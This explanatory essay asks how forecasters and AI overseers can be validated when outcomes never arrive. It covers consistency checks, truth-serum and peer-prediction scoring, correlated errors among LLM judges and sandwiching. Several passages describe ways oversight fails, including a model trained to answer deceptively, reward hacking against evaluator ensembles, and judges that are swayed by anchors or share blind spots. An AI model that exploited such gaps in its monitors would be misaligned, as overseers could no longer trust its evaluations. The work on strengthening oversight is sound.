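Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed more than a thousand forecasters through a ten-month tournament, randomly assigning each to be accountable for process, outcomes, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for both also improved accuracy more than accountability for process alone. However, forecasters accountable for process shared what they knew more effectively, which made people who read their explanations more accurate.

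The growing gap suggests that forecasters learned from results some things that the advice on good reasoning had left out. Conditions also favoured outcome accountability, because results arrived within months and forecasters could not improve their scores by changing the events they forecast, such as wars and elections. A manager with a profit target, by contrast, can often change the reported profit. For a thirty-year policy, the forecaster would get the result too late to learn from it.

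## Can judgement be scored when no outcome will ever arrive?

Researchers have found ways to score forecasts about a rejected policy, even though nobody can observe what effects it would have had. They can compare a forecaster's answers with one another or with other people's answers, or ask skilled forecasters to predict what another skilled group will say.

### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

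Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a country will have a carbon tax in 2060 and a 50% chance that it won't. If the forecaster will trade at those odds, an opponent can sell them a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the tax exists, and another for 50 cents that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the opponent collects $1.10, pays out $1 and keeps ten cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an opponent can construct one if and only if no probability distribution fits the forecasts.

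Nobody has to place the bets. A consistency check works like this:

1. The tester takes a question and writes others that logic ties to it, such as its negation or a rewording.
2. The forecaster answers each one separately, without seeing the others.
3. The tester measures how badly the answers break the rule that connects them, for instance by the profit an opponent could guarantee.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking whether an AI system's answers are consistent with each other when people can't verify them. An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the value of a position without pawns or castling, but it changed the program's valuation by more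 than 0.1, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions. They also asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it denied bail but would have granted it if their criminal record had been worse.

The same researchers asked language models for forecasts. GPT-3.5's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% on 53% of questions, and GPT-4's did so on 11%. GPT-4 did much worse on a harder rule, which requires P(A | B) × P(B) to equal P(B | A) × P(A), violating it badly in 59% of cases.

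*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested newer models on two simple checks, and most did very well. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used a more demanding test. They asked 15 recent models 14 overlapping questions, in separate sessions, about the chance that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. An opponent betting against the models could guarantee a profit ranging from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least consistent.

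They also asked the most consistent model about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, and could immediately measure its inconsistency at 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. But its consistency was fragile. Telling it that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its next-day forecasts less consistent. Putting all 14 questions in one query removed nearly all the inconsistency, presumably because the model could make its answers agree with each other, which takes no knowledge of stocks.

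### Does consistency go with accuracy?

More consistent forecasters are usually more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on a range of language-model forecasters and compared the violations with Brier scores on resolved questions. The overall correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and on how they measured violations. Results for individual checks varied widely. When violations were measured by guaranteed profit, a check on conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions, while the negation check had 0.60 on one and −0.36 on the other. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy across their 15 models, although some of those models may have seen the stock returns in training.

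This is partly because better models are better at both. But general ability doesn't seem to explain all of it, because errors on a broad knowledge test correlated with the Brier scores at only 0.38 and 0.55 in the study by Paleka and colleagues.

So the across-systems claim has some support, but the intervention claim has much less. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and adjusts the answers to fit together better. The adjustment made the forecaster more consistent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar with prompts. Instructions that cut GPT-4's serious negation failures from 11% to 3% raised its failures on reworded questions from 12.5% to 17%.

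The carbon-tax forecasts show why repairing a contradiction may gain so little. Changing them from 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% makes them consistent, but improves the sum of their Brier scores by only 0.005, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the tax exists and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. In either case, one of the two forecasts gets worse. A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent and know nothing. Answering 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including negation. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

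*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of making GPT-5.1's forecasts logically consistent. Two of them removed every violation. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while having a language model reconcile them without special training made it 4.0% worse. The paper's own method trained a model to reconcile the forecasts using the written reasoning behind each one. It left some violations in place but improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% when the reasoning was withheld. The reasoning therefore contained useful information that the probabilities did not. But the model learned to use that information by training on questions with known outcomes, which are not available for a thirty-year policy.

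### The Bayesian truth serum

Consistency checks need only one forecaster. Peer prediction needs several, and it pays each of them according to how their answer relates to the others' answers. The crudest version pays people for agreeing, which gives anyone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, gets around this by asking a second question:

1. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will pick each answer.
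2. The organiser works out the actual share x and the average prediction y for every answer (y is a geometric mean).
3. A respondent who picked answer k and predicted the shares p receives

score = log(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ log(pⱼ / xⱼ)

The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of reviewers call a research proposal unsound and the average prediction was 20%, each of them gains log(1.5), or about 0.41. If the average prediction was 40%, each loses 0.29. The second term, which has a positive weight α, penalizes bad predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction, and with α = 1, predicting an even split when the real one is 30 to 70 lowers the score by 0.08.

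Honest answers have a higher expected score because people can treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose all the reviewers start out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 40% of them will find the proposal sound. A reviewer who finds it sound will expect 52% to agree, while one who finds it unsound will expect only 48% to call it sound. Each side therefore expects its own view to be more common than the crowd predicts. A reviewer who finds the proposal sound can expect the first term to add about 0.02 to their score if they say so and to subtract about 0.06 if they call it unsound. The penalty for bad predictions is the same whichever answer they give.

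This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everybody else is honest. The result assumes there are so many respondents that one answer hardly changes the shares. It also assumes that they all start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed and update them by Bayes' rule, and that people with different opinions end up with different expectations. Respondents must also care about their scores and not collude. The organiser doesn't have to know their starting beliefs.

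Truth-serum scoring has equilibria other than honesty. Suppose every reviewer answers by tossing a coin, without reading the proposal, and predicts an even split. The actual and predicted shares are then equal, so every answer scores log(1) = 0, and no single reviewer can do better by reading the proposal. Honesty gives a higher average score than this only if α is below 1. At α = 1, all the reviewers' scores always add up to zero, so the average is the same whether they are all honest or all toss coins. Rewarding simple agreement is worse, because reviewers who all write "sound" without reading get the maximum score. If every reviewer swapped "sound" and "unsound" in both answers and predictions, the truth-serum scores would be the same as under honesty.

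There is some evidence that the method works on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. Claiming to know those items lowered people's scores heavily, and people whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims. Lehmann (2024) reviews methods of this kind and concludes that they need more testing and that most are too complex to explain to participants. An incentive is unlikely to guide people who don't understand it, unless they trust the organiser's word that honest answers score better.

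An honest answer can still be false. *Surprising Popularity* explains a related method for finding the true answer, which is to pick the one that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of a group think Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% correctly choose Canberra. The people who know the answer also know how common the mistake is, so the average prediction for Canberra might be only 25%. The method picks Canberra because its actual share is higher than that. But this depends on a minority who know the answer and expect others to get it wrong, and there may be no such minority for a plan to control AI systems that don't exist yet.

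### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to score language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer (the target) is, first without seeing another model's answer (the source) and then after seeing it. The source earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

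If seeing the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 20%, the source scores log(2), about 0.69. This is meant to reward well-informed, honest answers, which help the expert predict others' answers, including their mistakes. The main theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score, provided everyone shares the same starting beliefs. A second theorem relaxes that condition if there are many participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population.

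The researchers tested the method on about 37,000 questions with known answers, which they used only to measure accuracy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer deceptively, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. In a separate test of how well scores revealed deception, direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size.

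This result is striking for anyone who hopes to oversee strong systems with weak ones, but the conditions favoured the method. The answers for the training experiment came from four copies of one model, and only one copy was instructed to deceive, so most of the answers were honest. The theorems also don't cover collusion. The same training had little effect on ordinary models, which suggests that it gets a model to say what it already knows without teaching it more. It could therefore help an overseer who suspects an AI adviser of hiding its real opinion of a plan, but it would not help much if that opinion is wrong.

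### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a simpler scheme for forecasters:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into groups that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The closer the prediction is to that median, the more the forecaster earns.

A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and aim for the truth has no better strategy than to do the same.

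Researchers used questions that did resolve to test whether people forecast as well when rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters as when rewarded for matching outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about three and a half weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which were offered prizes for coming closest to what happened, prizes for coming closest to the superforecasters' predictions, or prizes by lottery. The typical standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the superforecaster group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the superforecaster group did slightly worse than the outcome group (−0.51 against −0.61).

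Trying to match skilled forecasters improved accuracy nearly as much as trying to match actual outcomes did. But the test used short-range questions, on which superforecasters have a proven record. Nobody has much of a record on questions about the distant future, so a forecaster can match the panel perfectly there and still learn little about the truth.

The scheme has uninformative equilibria too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all submit the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could agree on zero without any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling, and any of these answers would win the prize. If everyone knows that one of them always does the modelling, and that careful work leads to the same number, 500 million is the only equilibrium left. These conditions are more plausible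 when the forecasters are skilled and have reputations to protect, but they are still assumptions about how people behave.

A forecaster who has read an important article that nobody else has seen will also earn more by ignoring it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, though the finder still has to convince enough teammates to move the median. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic has a financial reason to report the same optimism.

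In August 2020 the researchers used the method on questions that nobody can resolve. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

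The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The pooled median was 280,000 deaths for 2020, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the country had already recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters had allowed for some of this uncertainty, since the 2020 total was close to their 75th percentile. These errors don't prove that the policy ranking was wrong, but the agreement between the teams is not much evidence that it was right. The teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though they often looked at looser versions.

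*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues for using reciprocal scoring in tournaments on existential risk, where feedback is slow and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded. The 2022 tournament on long-term risks applied the idea by also asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. It matters a great deal which group's forecasts they are asked to predict. If the median forecast for a risk is 10% among experts and 2% among superforecasters, someone who predicts both medians correctly gets full marks twice, but nobody has learned which group is closer to the truth.

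### Passing every check and still being wrong

The methods catch different faults, so an overseer could reasonably use them together.

| Fault | Consistency checks | Bayesian truth serum | Reciprocal scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster's answers contradict each other | Reveal it | Doesn't test for it | Doesn't test for it |
| One person lies and the rest are honest | Miss it if the lies fit together | Lowers the liar's expected score | Lowers the liar's score if the lie is far from the other group's median |
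| Everyone gives the same stock answer | Miss it if the answers fit together | Gives everyone zero | Gives everyone full marks |
| Most people honestly make the same mistake | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row is the worrying one for process-based oversight. Suppose two panels review a method for controlling advanced AI, and the method would fail. In each panel, nine of the ten members sincerely give it a 90% chance of working, perhaps because they all learned from the same research, and the tenth gives it 20%. Everyone's probabilities for success and failure add up to 100%, so everyone passes the consistency checks. Both medians are 90%, so under reciprocal scoring the majority get perfect scores, and the dissenters would lose money by reporting what they believe.

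The truth serum does no better. Suppose 90% of the reviewers answer that the method will work, and the reviewers had predicted on average that 85% would say so. Each reviewer in the majority earns log(0.90/0.85), about 0.06, before the penalty for bad predictions. The other 10% are right, but the average prediction for their answer was 15%, so each of them loses 0.41. A real outcome would reverse the ranking, because the majority's forecast would get a Brier score of 0.81 and the dissenters' forecast would get 0.04, where lower is better. But if the developers choose a different method, that outcome never arrives, and the dissenters keep their lower truth serum scores.

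## When does validation become circular, and what breaks the circle?

Validation is circular when it tests a score against a reference standard that comes from the same judgement, data or model as the score. The comparison can reveal only the mistakes that the two don't share. Suppose a developer tests one review panel by comparing its ratings with a second panel's, and the ratings match almost perfectly because both panels make the same mistake. The comparison can't reveal that mistake.

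### When the score and the standard share a source

Suppose the owner of the firm with the AI adviser writes a rubric that gives points for citing past cases, naming a risk and including a fallback plan. A model and a consultant each use it to score the same 200 old recommendations, and their scores correlate at 0.9. The owner has learned that these features are easy to spot, but even a correlation of 1 wouldn't show whether recommendations that have them make more money.

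A shared source can be harder to notice than a shared rubric. Penda's officers revised records to satisfy one language model, and other language models then rated those records. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 as their reference standard and gave it the same instructions as the judge it was checking.

Using two judges seems to help because questions on which they disagree get a second look. If each judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the chance that an answer they agree on is correct depends on how often they make mistakes on the same questions.

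| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 12% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Judges agree | 68% | 84% |
| Right when they agree | 94% | 86% |

The second pair agrees more often, but its agreement is less reliable. If the judges always made the same mistakes, they would agree on everything and be right 80% of the time. A developer who picks judges for high agreement could therefore end up with the worse pair.

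To get a clean answer key, researchers often keep only the labels that raters agree on. (*TASTE* used a related filter, based on the researchers' confidence.) If the developer keeps the 84% of questions that the second pair agrees on, the key is wrong on one question in seven. A new judge that makes the same mistakes as that pair scores 100% against this key, while a judge that is always right scores 86%.

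### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Faults in the answer keys may explain part of this, because when a key is wrong, good models that agree on the true answer are counted as sharing a mistake.

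Shared mistakes distort the scores that one model gives another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers in place of the answer key, this judge overrated models weaker than itself because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. This bias is a problem if the judge has to oversee systems more capable than itself.

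In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judge models marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against a key, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. After controlling for accuracy, all nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Picking a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

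Larger panels help surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine leading models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

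independent judges. Here ρ was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A third of the items came from those that people disagreed on most, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

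Averaging judges' scores reduces the mistakes they make separately but not the ones they share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Their average has less than a third of one evaluator's random noise, but it reduces bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so it is almost as biased as a single evaluator's score.

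Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models with downloadable weights on true and false claims. Depending on the data, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The paper gives the share of false claims that both judges accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The same formula covers the table above, where both error rates are 20% and ρ is 0.5. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the models' internal states, but lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading them it rose slightly. The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. For two judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, cutting ρ from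 0.36 to 0.26 cuts their joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, while cutting both error rates to 15% and leaving ρ alone cuts them to 6.8%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a developer cannot detect the shared part of the judges' error from their scores without outside information or further assumptions. Suppose three judges all give a plan 80 points. The plan may deserve 80, or it may deserve 50 and all three scores may be 30 points too high. In both cases the scores are identical and the judges show no disagreement. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help, and peer prediction has the same limitation.

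Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. Nobody has measured how far models share errors when they judge thirty-year policies, and measuring it would require knowing which judgements were wrong.

### Grading the reasoning after the result is known

Validation can also go wrong when the outcomes are real. A reviewer who grades the reasoning behind old decisions often knows how those decisions turned out, and this affects the grade.

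In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The students had all the physician's information, so the result was not evidence of the decision's quality. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

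It also appeared in gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, other students rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people and found larger effects. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat a remembered rating, as some of the original students had. The bias again appeared among people who said outcomes should not count.

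Outcome bias can make a worthless process score look valid. Suppose an adviser makes 100 equally good recommendations and chance decides which 50 succeed. Reviewers who know the results call 70% of the successes well reasoned, but only 40% of the failures. Of the 55 "well-reasoned" recommendations, 35 succeeded (64%), compared with 15 of the other 45 (33%). The reasoning scores seem to predict success only because the reviewers' knowledge of the results influenced their scoring.

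Model judges have similar faults. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, where a judge may ignore broken reasoning when the final answer is right. Its example is an argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a report that models' comparisons of clinical histories shifted with the outcome in a way that resembles hindsight bias.

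Baron and Hershey think reviewers can sometimes reasonably consider results. If the decision maker knew things the reviewer doesn't, a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision. The firm's owner, who can't see which figures the adviser checked, may reasonably think less of a recommendation that lost money. But the owner can't then use the same loss to confirm that the low grade was accurate.

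### The experimenter's regress

Physicists have faced the same circle with instruments. In 1969 Joseph Weber reported that a large aluminium bar in Maryland was picking up about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar notes on work by the sociologist Harry Collins, six other detectors found nothing. Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five.

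Physicists disagreed about whether strong gravitational waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to find out, but to know whether a detector was good, they had to see whether it gave the right result. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, calls this the experimenter's regress. It arises because running such an experiment takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so other physicists can't confirm from a description that somebody did it properly. Collins interviewed the physicists and found that they also judged one another's results by factors such as the size of the laboratory, the prestige of the university and the experimenter's nationality.

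Some of Weber's critics tried to settle the matter by calibration. They sent electrical pulses of known strength into their bars, persuaded Weber to do the same, and found their own detectors at least as sensitive. Collins objects that this assumes the bar responds to a pulse as it would to a gravitational wave. One physicist at the time objected that a pulse at one end of a bar differs from a wave acting on all of it, and tried a small rotating bar as a source instead.

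*Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes the philosopher Allan Franklin's reply that calibration lets physicists check an instrument independently of how they interpret its results. Franklin's case seems stronger here. Calibration rested on an assumption, but a much narrower one than "Weber is right", and the physicist with the rotating bar could test it separately. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) finds common ground between the two sides and treats the dispute as both social and evidential.

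Process-based oversight has its own version of the regress. To check whether an overseer judges plans well, developers need to know which plans are good, and for plans without outcomes they have to ask an overseer. The physicists eventually escaped their regress. Collins notes that since the detection of gravitational waves in September 2015, which mainstream physicists accept, physicists can judge an experiment by whether it gives the expected result. Developers can't wait for a similar event to validate an overseer of plans that nobody will carry out.

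### How thermometers improved without a perfect thermometer

The philosopher Hasok Chang found a more hopeful case in the history of temperature. A thermometer shows how far a liquid has expanded. To turn that into a temperature, its maker has to know how the liquid expands as it warms, and finding that out seems to require a thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, shows how much the choice of liquid mattered. All the thermometers read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

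In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on any theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, since they should at least do that whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed because their glass expands too. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another kind read 354. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, so Regnault chose air. One part of the air thermometer still relied on a mercury thermometer, but only for a small correction, and mercury was accurate enough for that.

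Chang calls this epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains it, people start an inquiry from an imperfect position and use the results to correct that position. The corrections don't amount to a final proof. Regnault never showed that air expands evenly with temperature, and Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that someone still had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

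The evidence was weaker still at furnace temperatures, which Regnault had not tested. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured heat by how much a piece of clay shrank. His critics timed how long hot objects took to cool, or used the expansion of air. NYU's notes on a later chapter quote Chang's view that each of these standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. But cooling and expansion are different processes and can go wrong for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the realist explanation for such agreement, which is that the methods respond to the same facts.

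Several things that helped with temperature are missing when people judge reasoning.

Regnault's test assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time, but two experts who weigh novelty and feasibility differently may both be right to score a proposal differently. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* draws the same contrast between temperature and quality of life, whose meaning people can't standardise. An overseer can reduce the problem by estimating something more definite, such as the chance that a plan meets a stated target within five years.

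Agreement within one type of instrument is also a much weaker test when the instruments score reasoning instead of temperature. A program that counts words would pass Regnault's test because it gives the same text the same score every time, but the forecasting studies showed that length barely predicts accuracy. Mercury and air thermometers also had little reason to make the same errors, whereas language models may share errors because they learn from much of the same text.

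Finally, unlike water, a system in training changes its behaviour in ways that get better readings, so what overseers measure changes while they improve the instrument.

Repeatedly checking standards against each other works for reasoning when the standards differ enough. In mathematics, researchers have compared human labels of each step with answer keys and logic-checking programs, and each of the three has exposed faults in the others. But for a plan to control future AI systems, nearly every available standard is someone's judgment from reading the plan.

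### Planted errors and hidden answers

A tester can put known mistakes into sound work and count how many the overseer finds. The tester only has to remember which lines were changed, not solve the whole problem. If the overseer catches 40 of 50 planted errors and also finds eight natural ones, the 80% catch rate suggests that there were ten natural errors and two remain. But this assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the overseer catches only 20% of natural errors, there were 40, and 32 remain. Weber's critics made the same kind of assumption when they calibrated gravitational-wave detectors with electrical pulses.

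Overseers may also try harder if they know they are being tested. Gravitational-wave teams deal with this by secretly adding fake signals to real data. Collins (2011) describes how physicists spent 18 months arguing over what to say about an effect, knowing throughout that it might be fake. Mixing planted errors into ordinary work at random would similarly hide the test from an AI overseer, provided it can't recognise them. Even a perfect catch rate would not show that the errors affect outcomes, and most treatment errors in Penda's clinics apparently didn't.

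Sandwiching tests the overseer's whole verdict. The overseer judges an AI system's answers to questions that experts can answer, but cannot consult the experts or see their answers until the end. The system is more capable than the overseer but less capable than the experts, hence the name. Suppose overseers are right 55% of the time alone and 70% with a new oversight tool, while experts are right 90% of the time. The tool has then closed 15 points of the 35-point gap between unaided overseers and experts. Goel and colleagues used a similar design with models as the overseers, and the hidden answer key exposed the Qwen judge's wrong ranking.

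Sandwiching relies on three assumptions: the experts are right, the answers have not leaked into the overseer's training data, and an overseer who does well on questions with known answers will also do well on those without. The last is the hardest to defend, because the questions that experts can settle may be just the ones where good reasoning is easy to recognise. Sandwiching also becomes impossible once a system is better than every expert, because it needs experts who are more capable than the system.

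### Standards built by different methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test of agreement, in which researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Measurements of one trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method.

Suppose a model rates plans for soundness and for clear writing, and a team of engineers rates the same two things after redoing the calculations. The model's soundness ratings correlate at 0.3 with the engineers' soundness ratings, but at 0.8 with its own ratings for clear writing. The model is probably rating plans as sound because they are well written. A developer who had compared only the soundness ratings of two similar models might have found a correlation of 0.85 and stopped checking.

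The test assumes that the methods don't share their mistakes. Afrin and Shihab derive a similar requirement mathematically. If developers use one stronger judge as the standard, they can't distinguish its random errors from an error that all the weaker judges share. They can if they use two standards whose errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab consider independence most credible when the standards work differently, as a program that verifies answers and a separate model judge do, and less credible for two related language models. Engineers and models may still share a mistake if both learned it from the same textbooks.

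### Predictions before results, and randomised changes

To prevent outcome bias, overseers can record their scores before any results arrive, along with the definition of success and the success rate they expect at each score. Registering the predictions also stops developers from trying many rubrics and reporting the one that happened to work. If they run independent tests of 20 useless rubrics at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to predict success.

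Registration helps only if somebody keeps every prediction, including those that turn out wrong, and results arrive. It also depends on the scores not affecting the results, for instance by determining which plans get the best staff.

Random assignment deals with that last problem. Developers can leave the scores out of staffing decisions and assign tasks by lottery, half to the usual process and half to one with an extra check, then compare real outcomes. Nobody has to decide which reasoning was better, and easy tasks fall into both groups by chance. This is the only method here that tests the intervention claim directly. The comparison needs enough outcomes to detect the difference, and people in one group must not pick up habits from the other.

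Developers can also test an overseer without outcome data by randomising what it sees. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judge that could inspect a finished database transfer. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, but after seeing a false verdict from a supposed expert, it scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether earlier scores sway a judge. An explicit warning, tried in only one case, did not reduce the effect.

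Asking a judge to explain its verdict is a poor substitute for an experiment that tests what sways it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as recent or as coming from an expert, but their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels. An experiment can show that a label sways the verdict, but not that the verdict without the label is right, so developers still need a standard from outside the judge.
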